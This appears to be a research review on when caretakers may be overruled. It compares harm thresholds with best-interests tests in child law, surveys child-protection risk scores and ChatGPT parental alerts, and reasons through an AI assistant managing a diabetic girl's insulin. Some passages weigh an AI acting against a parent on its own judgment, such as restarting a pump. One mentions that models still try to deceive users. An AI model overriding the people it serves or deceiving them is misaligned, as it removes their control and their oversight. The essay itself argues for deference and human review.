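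According to Archard and colleagues, Birchley found that clinicians rarely mentioned harm, although they often treated pain and suffering as limits. In *The harm threshold*, Birchley (2019) accepted that the interviews gave some support to the claim that hospitals already use a threshold. But the interviews also suggest that staff let some children's treatment continue because they dread a court case. If a boy spends three more weeks on a ventilator for that reason, nobody has judged those weeks to be harmless. Changing the legal test wouldn't help him unless it also made his doctors more willing to go to court.

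Only 49 of the 234 people whom the researchers approached replied, so these clinicians may not be typical.

### When investigators disagree

Child protection offers a better test of consistency, because some American agencies assign families to investigators more or less at random. The economist Joseph Doyle used this in a 2007 study of Illinois, where investigators took cases in rotation. Later research used a similar system in Michigan. *Can a House be a Home?* (Gross, 2018) reports that some investigators recommend removing children more often than others. With random assignment, differences between the families are unlikely to explain this.

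A threshold can settle nearly all cases and still leave the outcome to chance for families near the line. Suppose a lenient investigator removes two of every hundred children she sees, and a strict one would remove the same two and two more. They agree on 98 of the hundred children, but half of those the strict investigator removes would have stayed at home if the lenient one had handled their case.

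We can't tell from this variation whether harm is more or less determinate than best interests, because nobody has compared how investigators applying different tests judge the same families. Some investigators may also look harder for evidence than others. Birchley argues that social outcomes are less certain than medical ones, so the state needs to be more cautious about taking children into care than about overruling parents on a treatment. If social workers' ratings in the example could be wrong by 20 points instead of 10, the disputable range would run from 0 to 40.

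The use of a threshold can also change over time. Neefjes cites research showing that the number of children under care and supervision orders in England more than doubled between 2007 and 2017, although the courts still applied section 31. More children may have been in danger, or local authorities may have become more willing to go to court.

### Fewer disputes, a default answer and cheaper mistakes

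Even an indeterminate threshold might be worth having if it led to fewer disputes, gave judges a default when in doubt, or made mistakes less damaging.

A harm threshold should reduce disputes about ordinary family life. Most choices of school, diet or minor treatment come nowhere near serious harm on any plausible definition, so outsiders can leave them alone without working out what would be best. If Neefjes is right about which cases reach court, this benefit mostly disappears there. A threshold could also change who has to bring a case. In one English case, the parents of a child with leukemia disagreed about an experimental treatment with a 10 percent chance of a cure. Neefjes thinks a threshold might keep the hospital from bringing such a case, but the parents might then have to sue each other.

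A harm threshold has the more secure benefit of giving a default answer, but that answer comes from the presumption in favor of parents, which the best-interests standard could also include. For example, a court could overrule parents only if it rated another option more than 20 points higher than theirs. Given the limits on error, it would then never impose an option that was truly worse. Parents could nearly always choose between options worth 70 and 75, but would always be overruled if they chose an option worth 25 over one worth 75. They would have less freedom than under a harm threshold. Whether they deserve more depends on the moral argument between McDougall and Birchley, which indeterminacy doesn't settle.

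To compare the effects of mistakes, suppose that overruling a child's parents sets her back 15 points through conflict and lost trust. If a court seeking the best option wrongly replaces a choice worth 75 points with one worth 70, she loses 20 points. If a court applying the threshold wrongly overrules a choice worth 28 in favor of one worth 75, it has exceeded its powers, but she is still 32 points better off. Mistaken interventions are therefore much less harmful to children under the threshold. A judge can give children some of the same protection under the best-interests standard by counting the harm intervention does, as English judges must when they ask whether an order is better than no order.

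Mistakes in the other direction cause large losses. If a court rates a parental choice at 22 when it is really worth 12, it will let the choice stand, and the child will miss a gain of 48 points.

#### Children just above the line

A harm threshold leaves some children worse off even when nobody makes a mistake. If a girl's parents make a choice worth 45 points to her and the doctors' choice is worth 75, intervention would leave her 15 points better off after subtracting its downsides, but the threshold forbids it. A Dutch court faced a similar choice about a child with kidney failure who was stable on dialysis. Doctors wanted to do a transplant, mainly to prevent serious heart disease in adulthood. The court refused to authorize it because the child could decide later. Neefjes thinks the best-interests standard would probably have allowed the operation, since some of the damage would happen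 during childhood.

The investigator studies help to measure this drawback, because they compare children in borderline cases, where placement depended on which investigator the child got. *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (Gross and Baron, 2022) found that foster care in Michigan improved these children's safety and education. The gains emerged after they left foster care, when most were back with their birth parents, which suggests that the parents had improved. *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline?* (Baron and Gross, 2022) found that placement also substantially reduced such children's chances of being arrested, convicted or imprisoned as adults. Lenient investigators who left these children at home, perhaps out of respect for their parents, therefore made them worse off on average.

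Doyle had found nearly the opposite in Illinois, where children near the line, especially older ones, tended to do better if they stayed at home. Where the line should be may therefore depend on how good local foster care is and what help families can get without it. Gross and Baron concluded that states can't safely reduce foster care unless they provide more effective help at home. In England, even a supervision order requires significant harm, so a family that falls just short of that threshold can get such help only by accepting it voluntarily.

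## What triggers action when AI systems judge that a child may be at risk?

Some American child-protection agencies now use software to help decide which families an investigator should visit. OpenAI warns some parents when a teenager's conversations with its chatbot, ChatGPT, suggest serious danger. In each case, people review the software's output before anyone acts on it, and none of these systems overrules a parent by itself.

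| System | Trigger | Who reviews it | What happens next | Does it overrule a parent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT self-harm alert | Messages that suggest a serious risk of self-harm | Trained OpenAI reviewers | The linked parent gets a warning | No |
| ChatGPT violence alert | OpenAI bans the teenager's account over conversations about violent acts | Trained OpenAI reviewers | The linked parent gets a warning | No |
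| Allegheny County's screening tool | A report of neglect, with a high score making investigation the default | A call screener and a supervisor | An investigator may visit | No, only a court can order a child's removal |
| A similar tool in Colorado | A report of abuse or neglect | A team of about five social workers | An investigator may visit | No |

### ChatGPT's alerts to parents

OpenAI's alerts to parents work only if a parent and a teenager have agreed to link their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it finds. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone alert, unless the parent has opted out. The company accepts that it will sometimes raise a false alarm, and thinks this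 is better than staying silent.

OpenAI's current help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, adds the second trigger for alerting parents, a ban for conversations about acts of violence. OpenAI introduced this trigger in July 2026. An update to the Swedish edition of OpenAI's announcement, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), says that these alerts aren't meant to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. Parents learn what kind of concern the reviewers found, but they can't read the conversations. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts at any time, and the parent is notified if the teenager does.

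An alert overrides the teenager's privacy, but it leaves the caretaker in charge and gives her information she can use to make a decision. OpenAI would override the caretaker only if it bypassed her, for example by sending the police to the house after she had asked it not to.

In September 2025 the company was still working out when to contact the police or emergency services. It gave the example of an imminent threat to life when it couldn't reach a parent. That is a borderline case, because a parent who can't be reached hasn't refused anything. The current help page describes only warnings to parents.

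Other parts of the system limit parents' choices without overruling their decisions. A father can turn off the extra filter for sensitive content, but other protections for teenagers may stay on. OpenAI then declines to provide some content, but the father can still let his son see it elsewhere.

The alerts are least suitable when the parent is the danger. Suppose a girl writes that she wants to die because her father beats her, and he is the parent linked to her account. Her messages could trigger an alert to him. OpenAI promises to share only what a parent needs to keep the teenager safe, but it doesn't explain on the help page what its reviewers do in such a case. Each teenager can link to only one parent, so if hers have separated, her mother would hear nothing. (Adults who use ChatGPT can choose for themselves whom OpenAI should notify if they seem suicidal.)

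According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), Character.AI had introduced similar parental controls in March 2025. Its users talk to invented characters, often for company.

There is little evidence on whether such safeguards protect anyone. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth*, reviewed 100 studies of children and AI and found that researchers had built few of the safeguards they had proposed and evaluated even fewer. In one 2025 test cited in the review, even the best moderation system missed about a third of risky conversations between young people and AI. Other researchers simulated teenagers in crisis and found that companion chatbots responded badly in nearly 80 percent of cases. These studies didn't test OpenAI's alerts, but they suggest that a child may be at risk even when a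 parent receives no warning.

### When do parents and experts want an alert?

In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked American parents and child development experts to read real conversations between young people and Character.AI's characters. The researchers chose eight excerpts from 253 conversations donated by 11 users aged 13 to 21. After five pilot interviews, they interviewed eight parents and 13 experts, usually for two to three hours each. Each of these participants was assigned four excerpts and discussed what was worrying, where the limits should be and what the company should do.

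Parents tended to rate a conversation as high risk after a single alarming sign, such as a mention of suicide or some flirting. Experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence on the character. Experts preferred to involve other people only in a crisis, and otherwise to rely on safeguards aimed at the teenager. Parents wanted alerts about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters as well as crises, with summaries of risky conversations and advice on how to discuss them.

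Suppose a boy writes once, after failing an exam, that he wishes he were dead. Most of the parents would probably want to know that evening, while the experts might wait to see whether he wrote it again. Waiting protects his privacy and avoids many false alarms, but it could be fatal if the first message is the only one. OpenAI's test of acute distress is closer to what the experts wanted, although a single message may be enough to start a review.

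Parents also worried that the characters would promote views on sexual identity or politics that conflicted with their family's beliefs. An alert about that would serve the parents' authority over their child's upbringing more than the child's safety. A company could avoid defining harm by letting each family set its own triggers, but the resulting alerts might harm a gay teenager.

The main study had only 21 participants, so it can't show how common these views are. Four of the experts completed only part of it, and the researchers counted anyone who was both a parent and an expert as an expert. The young people supplied the conversations, but the researchers interviewed adults, so we don't learn when teenagers themselves would want a parent to know.

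### Scores for families reported to a hotline

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. State law requires an investigation when a report about a child to the county's hotline alleges abuse. For other reports, which are mostly about neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator, and the tool affects only these reports.

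Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan describe the software in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. It combines records of the household's past contact with child protection, the courts, the jail and other county services. It uses them to estimate the chance that a court will remove each child from home within two years if the county investigates. It converts the estimates into scores from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household.

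If that score is 18 or more and one of the children is young enough, the screener sees a "high risk" label instead of a number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor decides against it. Some low-scoring families get a recommendation against investigation, and for everyone else the screener decides without a default. Investigators don't see the score when they visit.

The county describes the tool as advice, and staff do make the decision. But for the highest scores, an investigation goes ahead unless staff act to stop it, so a supervisor who does nothing has in effect followed the software. There is some evidence that staff don't follow it blindly. Rittenhouse and her co-authors cite a study which found that when a technical fault produced some wrong scores, screeners were less likely to follow those scores.

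Even a high score is weak evidence against a particular parent. Under a similar tool used in Colorado, a child with the top score of 20 had a 48 percent chance of removal within two years, and a child with a score of 15 had a 14 percent chance. An agency that removed every child who scored 20 would take many whom investigators and courts would have left at home. Under *Re J*, an English court couldn't make a care order on the score alone, because the order must rest on proved facts.

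The household score can also mislead. ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, a critical audit of an earlier version of Allegheny's tool, describes a hypothetical report about a five-year-old who scores 5, while his ten-year-old sibling scores 10 and his fifteen-year-old sibling scores 18. The screener would see a high-risk family, although the child in the report has a low score.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

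The best evidence on these tools comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomized trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20. For the rest, they saw no score. The teams did not have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

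Grimon and Mills then checked hospital records from the whole state. When the score was available, injury admissions fell by 21 percent, from about 17 to about 13 per hundred children, but this narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was just significant (p = 0.046). The share of children with extremely bad results on the index fell from about 1.5 percent to 0.6 percent, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

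The size of these effects is uncertain, but a check supports them. Among the children whose scores should have been available, a temporary fault hid the scores of 11 percent, and those children did about as well as the control group.

The teams got better at choosing which families to investigate, without investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores. Investigations rose among children who later turned out to have been in danger and fell among healthier ones. The teams' notes suggest the score saved them from searching through a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Many high-scoring families had also had a recent visit, so another would have added little.

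A child can be at high risk without gaining much from an investigation, and the software estimated only the risk. Grimon and Mills calculated that the teams with the score probably did better than the software would have done alone. They had to estimate this indirectly because letting the software decide would have been neither legal nor practical.

### Do the scores widen racial gaps?

Critics fear that software trained on past decisions will repeat the biases in those decisions. The ACLU found that the version it audited would have labeled 33 percent of Black households high risk, compared with 20 percent of other households.

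That doesn't settle whether the tool made things worse, because screeners were already treating families unequally. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied nearly 80,000 reports to Allegheny County from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, and reduced the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48 percent. Most of the change was among high-scoring families, for whom investigation had become the default.

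Allegheny County DHS's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* gives larger figures for narrower groups, including an 83 percent fall in the investigation gap among the highest-risk reports. But the county did not introduce the tool at random, and a summary of the evaluation it commissioned, Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), credits the improvement to the tool together with the accompanying policy changes. Two of the three researchers who produced the 3.3-point estimate also helped build the tool, as Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) records.

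According to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the gap between Black and white children in cases opened for services narrowed because the county opened more cases on white children. The smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the county leaves more Black families alone. The evaluation found no sign that screeners had become more consistent, but Rittenhouse and colleagues later found that screeners differed less from one another in how unequally they treated Black and white families.

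In Colorado, the gap closed in the opposite way. Without the score, Black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children at similar risk. With it, the rates were about the same. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. The gap in harm between Black children and other children also appeared to shrink, but that could easily be chance.

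The ACLU's more basic objection is that the tool predicts what the agency will do rather than what will happen to the child. If a high score leads to an investigation and the investigation leads to a removal, the removal counts as evidence that the score was right. This weakens Rittenhouse and colleagues' finding that errors fell for both races, because they used removals to define an error. The Colorado trial avoids this problem by using hospital records.

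The federal government now supports these tools. The Justice Department was reportedly scrutinizing Allegheny's in 2023, according to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026). But by March 2026 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) was promoting such tools in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), and in August it gave ten jurisdictions a total of $6 million for pilots, according to OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026).

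### Developers' rules for a model's own judgment

Unlike a risk score, an AI model with access to email could in principle contact a school or the police without being asked. Whether it does will depend partly on the rules its developer has trained it to follow.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, as Schneider did in custody law, because rules can't anticipate every situation. But they think clear rules make more sense when mistakes would be very serious, when a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when people could exploit its flexibility. All three conditions could apply to reporting a parent. For example, a father in a custody fight might tell a model false stories about the mother.

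The constitution gives human oversight of AI priority over the model's own ethical views, even when the model is confident that it is right. If an authorized person told Claude to stop messaging a child's school, it should stop, even if it was sure the child was in danger. This rule protects people's ability to correct AI systems, not parents' authority over their children, and it doesn't require Claude to obey every user instruction. It therefore doesn't by itself settle whether Claude may act against a parent's wishes when nobody has told it to stop.

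OpenAI's *Model Spec* treats the pursuit of wrong goals as one of the main risks from AI. To address this, the October 2025 version tells the assistant to follow a "chain of command", which ranks its instructions by authority. A model that decided on its own to investigate a user's family would probably be pursuing a goal that nobody had given it. OpenAI has since updated the document to clarify how models should relate to teenagers (August 2026, described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*), and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another update on October 29 that covered human intent and oversight.

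Written rules also don't guarantee that an AI system will follow them. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always act as the constitution intends.

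## Should an AI overrule a caretaker only to prevent serious harm?

Hardly anyone has written about whether an AI system may overrule a parent, or what test it should apply. The closest work concerns robots that remind patients to take their medicine, software agents that ask a person before taking risky steps, and a proposal to define AI safety in terms of the boundaries around people. Beyond that, we have to reason by analogy from child law and medical ethics, where a human judge or doctor makes the decision.

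Suppose a software assistant manages the medicines of Nora, an eight-year-old with type 1 diabetes who lives with her father. The assistant reorders her prescriptions, reads her glucose sensor and can control her insulin pump. In March she becomes anemic, and her doctor suggests an iron infusion in hospital. Her father chooses iron syrup instead because Nora is frightened of hospitals. The syrup works more slowly, but the doctor considers it acceptable. In October her father reads that a strict diet cures diabetes, and he switches off the pump. Without insulin, Nora could become seriously ill within a day and die within a few days.

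ElliQ, a talking home robot, can already keep track of a user's medicines and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell, but it can't manage the user's money, even if asked (Berlinger et al., 2026). *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, a 2026 interview study with 20 developers, implementers and users, found that health-care agents sold as autonomous still work under near-total human oversight. An assistant that could restart a pump against a parent's wishes would go well beyond what these systems do.

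### From advice to force

The assistant could respond to Nora's father in four ways, each more intrusive than the one before.

| Action | He chooses the iron syrup | He stops the insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Explain the infusion, then help with the syrup | Explain that no diet can replace insulin |
| Decline to help | No, order the syrup | Refuse to cancel the insulin order or record doses she hasn't had |
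| Alert a person | No | Call her diabetes clinic, then an ambulance |
| Act against him | No | Restart the pump, if at all, only when nobody can reach her in time |

If the AI only advises or declines to help, the caretaker's decision stands. Calling the clinic bypasses him, but people still make the next decision. If child law is a good guide, only the last two actions need to pass an intervention test.

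The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built a similar scale into a robot. In Scientific American, they wrote that an ethical principle determined how often it reminded a patient to take a medicine. A later version, described in slides from Internet2 (2017), scores each action against seven duties. Reminding the patient loses no points for respect for her autonomy, warning her loses one and notifying someone loses two. According to AZoRobotics, the Andersons' robot backs off if a patient refuses a painkiller, but may insist or tell a human overseer if she can't survive without the drug. This is close to a harm threshold, but the robot overrules the patient herself rather than someone who decides for her.

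Even the mild actions can go too far. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that coached parents in talking to young children about emotions, described in *PACEE*. The Chinese parents they studied saw themselves as the primary decision-makers and were wary of an AI overstepping family boundaries. An assistant that brought up the infusion every morning would soon feel like pressure. Declining to help can also amount to force. If the assistant controls the only key to the medicine cabinet, refusing to unlock it for the syrup blocks the father's decision as effectively as a court order would.

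### Why not do whatever is best for Nora?

An assistant designed to maximize welfare would act on whichever option it estimated to be best for Nora, however small the gain. If it rated the infusion at 75 on the earlier 100-point scale and the syrup at 70, it would book the infusion.

Those five points depend on how much a frightening day in hospital matters compared with some extra weeks of tiredness, and there is no agreed answer for the assistant to learn. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to actively help people flourish, but warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximize. They would let people and communities choose the goals that a system pursues for them. An eight-year-old can't make many of those choices, so their proposal leaves open who should make them for her.

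The five points may also be nothing but error. Suppose the syrup and the infusion are equally good for Nora, and the assistant's errors in rating each one follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. Half of the time it will rate the infusion higher, by an average of 5.6 points. A more careful maximizer would subtract the damage that overruling a parent does, which was 15 points in the earlier example. It would then leave most such families alone, but in 1.7 percent of cases its errors would still make the infusion look more than 15 points better. Across a million such homes, it would overrule about 17,000 parents for no benefit.

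A short formula shows when overruling a parent is worthwhile. Let *d* be the difference in value between the two options, *c* the damage done by overruling, and *p* the chance that the assistant is right when it and the father disagree. The expected gain to Nora is

*pd* − (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* = (2*p* − 1)*d* − *c*.

If the assistant and the father are equally good judges, *p* is one half, so the first term disappears and Nora loses *c*. If five points are at stake and *c* is 15, even an assistant that was always right would leave her 10 points worse off by overruling him. With the insulin, perhaps 75 points are at stake, so the assistant needs to be right only a little more than 60 percent of the time. This is a reason to defer on close calls even if parents have no special rights.

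Doctors and judges make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same ones. If 5 percent of doctors overrate infusions, about 50,000 of a million families get bad advice, and other doctors may notice. A single model that overrates infusions would give bad advice to all million families at once if it ran in every home. Asking a different model may not help much, because leading language models are far more alike in their values than human populations are, according to research that Laukkonen and colleagues cite. A developer could correct the mistake everywhere with one update, but only after someone discovered it.

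Nora's father also needs to know in advance what the assistant will do. He can plan around a rule that it will call the clinic if she goes without insulin, but not around its latest estimate of her welfare, which might change with the next software update. A parent who expects the assistant to overrule him at any moment may unplug it, or tell it that his daughter has had doses she hasn't. The false record would make her less safe than if she had no assistant.

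### What would a threshold miss?

The same formula supports an objection to the harm threshold. Suppose Nora's father makes a choice worth 45 points to her when another is worth 75, and the assistant is right in 90 percent of such disagreements. The expected gain from overruling him is 0.8 × 30 − 15, or 9 points. But his choice isn't seriously harmful, so a harm threshold would forbid overruling him. Mnookin distrusted courts partly because they predict badly, and that reason would apply less to an AI system that predicted well.

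How much it would weaken depends on what the assistant is predicting. Developers can check its forecasts of Nora's glucose against what happens, but nobody can check its judgment that the infusion was worth the fear in the same way, because people disagree about that even afterwards. An AI system is therefore most likely to prove reliable on questions such as whether a child will collapse without insulin, where a harm threshold would already let it raise the alarm. The Colorado trial tested risk scores for investigations, but no trial seems to have compared an AI system with parents or courts on treatment choices.

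A more practical problem is that minor harms add up, as they might for Holly. Suppose Nora's father forgets the iron syrup twice a week, and after a year she is still pale, tired and behind at school. Laukkonen and colleagues call safety rules of this kind a "floor without ceiling", because a system can obey them all and still allow subtle long-term harm. A home assistant could handle this better than a clinic because it has a record of every dose. The threshold could apply to the whole record instead of each decision. The assistant would first suggest a syrup that Nora likes better, and would tell her doctor only if her blood tests got dangerously worse.

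To notice any of this, however, the assistant would have to monitor every family that used it, including those who had done nothing wrong, whereas a court usually waits until somebody brings it a case. Saha and colleagues found that smart-home and parent-child systems could also strengthen adults' control over children, and that adult involvement could discourage children from disclosing bullying or asking for help. If Nora knows that everything she says reaches her father, she may stop confiding in anyone. Welfare maximization would require even closer monitoring, because tiny differences in her welfare could change what the assistant should do. Under a harm threshold, the developer can limit monitoring to the pump, the sensor and the medicine cabinet, and exclude the family's conversations.

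A company could also interpret "serious" too broadly. If it feared lawsuits, it might gradually add skipped vitamins, late bedtimes and unusual religious beliefs to its list of dangers. A harm threshold interpreted broadly enough allows as much interference as a best-interests test. The company could instead publish a narrow rule, for example that the assistant will call the clinic if Nora's insulin has stopped for six hours and her glucose is above a stated level. Her father could then check whether the assistant had followed it. But a rule written for insulin would not cover unforeseen dangers, such as a new drug that reacts badly with the ones she already takes.

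### Safety as respect for boundaries

Some AI safety researchers have looked for a definition of danger that would hold everywhere and not depend on anyone's idea of a good life. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects proposals by Andrew Critch and David "davidad" Dalrymple to base this definition on the boundaries around living things. Critch defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and a national border.

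One way to make this precise uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which anything outside a system must act to affect the inside. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning more about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside. Davidad hoped that an AI system could check its plans against a model of the world and reject any that would break through people's blankets. He thought this was much less ambitious than teaching a machine all of human values and might be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Like a harm threshold, his approach is meant to identify the worst outcomes without first requiring agreement on the best ones.

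A dependent child is a hard case for this proposal. Inserting the needle for Nora's insulin pump breaks her skin every few days, sometimes while she protests. A younger child's caretaker lifts him, washes him and puts food in his mouth. A rule against crossing a child's boundary would forbid most of what keeps the child alive. But Nora's father doesn't cross her boundary when he switches off the pump, since the damage comes from inside her own body. According to the compilation, davidad similarly expected his scheme not to prevent cancer, because cancer develops within the blanket.

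It is also unclear which boundary the assistant should protect. Respecting the fence around the family's yard would mean keeping out of the father's decisions, but respecting the boundary around Nora may mean protecting her from him. Critch's list includes both the skin and the fence, and the definition doesn't rank them.

A commenter on the compilation objected that a surgeon crosses a patient's boundary without doing anything wrong, and the compilation's author replied that there is no conflict if the patient has consented. Nora is too young to consent, so her father does it for her. We then need to know when outsiders may set aside his consent or refusal, which is the question the boundary was supposed to settle. The author also suggested treating a broken promise of support as a kind of theft. On that view, Nora's father would be taking something from her by withholding insulin, but only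 because a parent owes his child insulin, and we couldn't use the boundary to work out what else he owes her.

Davidad designed the idea to prevent human extinction, not to supervise parents, and thought it would work against violence and pandemics. For Nora, it is most useful as a limit on the assistant itself, which shouldn't put anything into her body on its own initiative.

His work has since moved to other topics. He ran a research program on safe AI at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the program turned towards tools for mathematical assurance, with secure firewalls as a leading test case. He later became an adviser to the program. In *Dialogue*, a conversation with Gabriel Alfour from January 2026, he argued that the leading language models had come to understand what it means to be good. Alfour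 replied that neither people nor models had discovered this.

If davidad is right, an assistant might judge Nora's situation well without a formal definition of harm. But he accepted that models still often try to deceive their users. In another conversation that month, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he told Vals that optimizing single-dimensional measures of the world is "the root of all evil", so his view doesn't support welfare maximization. Even an assistant with excellent moral judgment would have no legal authority over somebody else's child.

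### A million homes

Suppose a company installs the assistant in one million homes, and a child is in serious danger in 1 percent of them, or 10,000. The assistant detects 90 percent of the dangerous homes and wrongly raises the alarm in 1 percent of the safe ones. It then raises 9,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones (1 percent of 990,000), so more than half of its alarms are false.

The next table varies the example. In its last row, a person checks every alarm, confirming 95 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones.

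| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of homes are dangerous | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1 percent of homes are dangerous | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 percent are dangerous, and a person checks each alarm | 8,550 | 990 | 90% |

As the middle row shows, fewer homes count as dangerous under a stricter harm threshold, so a larger share of the assistant's alarms will be false unless it gets better at recognizing those homes. The stricter test therefore needs clearer evidence as well as a graver harm. Nora's case has clear evidence, because the pump is off and her glucose is rising, but a vague suspicion of neglect based on a father's tone of voice would not be enough.

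The assistant may still be right to raise alarms despite these figures, because the number of false alarms a society should accept depends on what happens after each one. If a nurse makes a friendly call, 9,900 unnecessary calls may be justified by reaching 9,000 children in danger. But if the assistant takes over the child's treatment after each alarm, it does so wrongly in 9,900 homes.

More safe families face false alarms when the assistant repeats its judgments. If it makes a fresh judgment every month, with the same 1 percent error rate and independent errors, more than 112,000 safe families will face at least one false alarm in a year. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) warns that too many alerts can cause parents to miss the important ones, and tired reviewers could easily miss them too.

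### What must a person check?

Diekema wrote his eight conditions for state intervention, so applying them to an AI is an inference. Five carry over with little change. The danger to Nora is serious and imminent, she needs insulin to avoid it, insulin works, and it will do her far more good than harm.

The requirement to use the mildest effective measure is much stricter for an assistant than for a judge. A judge who finds that parents are about to let their child die may have no milder option than an order, but an assistant can nearly always call somebody. Danger should therefore count as imminent enough for the assistant to act alone only if the harm would happen before a person could get there. Nora has hours, so a call is enough. If her father instead told the assistant to give her ten times her usual dose, it would only have to refuse, so direct force is hard to justify even in the case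 that seems to call for it most.

Restarting the pump could also kill her. If the pump broke and her father gave her insulin with a pen that the assistant can't monitor, restarting it would add a second dose and could drive her glucose dangerously low. Anthropic similarly instructs its Claude models to avoid "drastic unilateral actions", according to rules quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026).

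Diekema also required that the state would act the same way in every similar case, and that most parents would find its action reasonable. Software can easily treat similar cases alike, but it will also repeat a bad decision in each of them. Developers could check whether most parents agree before they sell the product. Robohub tried something like this for care robots, asking readers what a robot should do when an elderly woman refuses her medicine.

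Meeting all eight conditions would still not give the assistant a court's authority. Diekema assumed a state with judges, hearings and appeals, which human review has to supply. The reviewer needs to phone the house, ask whether Nora has had insulin some other way, and hear her father's explanation, because a parent may refuse treatment out of fear of financial ruin, according to Bioethics Today. If he has stopped the insulin because he can't pay for it, providing it free will solve the problem without overruling him.

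*Think Before You Act*, a 2026 design for governing AI agents, shows what the assistant might send to the reviewer. When an agent faces a forbidden or irreversible action, or real uncertainty, it stops and reports what it intended to do, which rule applied and how it reasoned. Nora's reviewer would also need the raw sensor readings, because a summary could repeat the assistant's mistake. Waiting may also do irreversible damage if nobody answers the alarm, so the company would need reviewers on duty at all hours and a plan for when they don't respond.

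If Nora's father and the clinic still disagree, they need a fair way to settle it. When parents request treatment that may be useless, Children's Mercy recommends second opinions, an ethics committee, temporary measures and appeals. Most of these steps would also suit this dispute. The temporary measure would be to give Nora insulin until it is resolved, since she can't survive a long appeal without it.

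### An adult with dementia

Some adults also depend on a caretaker. According to Dwyer's *Clarifying Parens Patriae* (2025), legal systems treat about a third of people, including minors and people with dementia, as unable to govern their own lives. Suppose the assistant looks after the medicines of Ruth, who has dementia and whose son makes her medical decisions. He chooses a slower treatment for her anemia, and later stops her insulin. The assistant should treat him much as it treats Nora's father, by helping with the first choice and raising the alarm over the second.

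Ruth may have written down years ago which treatments she would refuse, and she may still understand some decisions well. If she refuses insulin herself while she is competent to do so, Mill's principle protects her, and neither her son nor the assistant has a right to force it on her, even out of concern. The assistant therefore needs to know whose decision it is before it asks how much harm the decision could do.

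In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who used AI systems for their health and daily life. They interviewed 31 directly and learned about the other 14 from doctors and relatives. Protections such as limits on what the AI could do and caregiver oversight helped people with severe impairment but could restrict those with mild impairment. Applying the same protections to everyone diagnosed with dementia would therefore take decisions away from many people who could still make them.

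Meng and colleagues also found that conflict between safety and autonomy became less visible as impairment worsened, because people became less able to notice restrictions or object to them. If Ruth stops complaining about the assistant, she may have come to trust it, or she may no longer be able to complain. Her son and her doctor would have to review the assistant's powers regularly, even in months when it raised no alarm.
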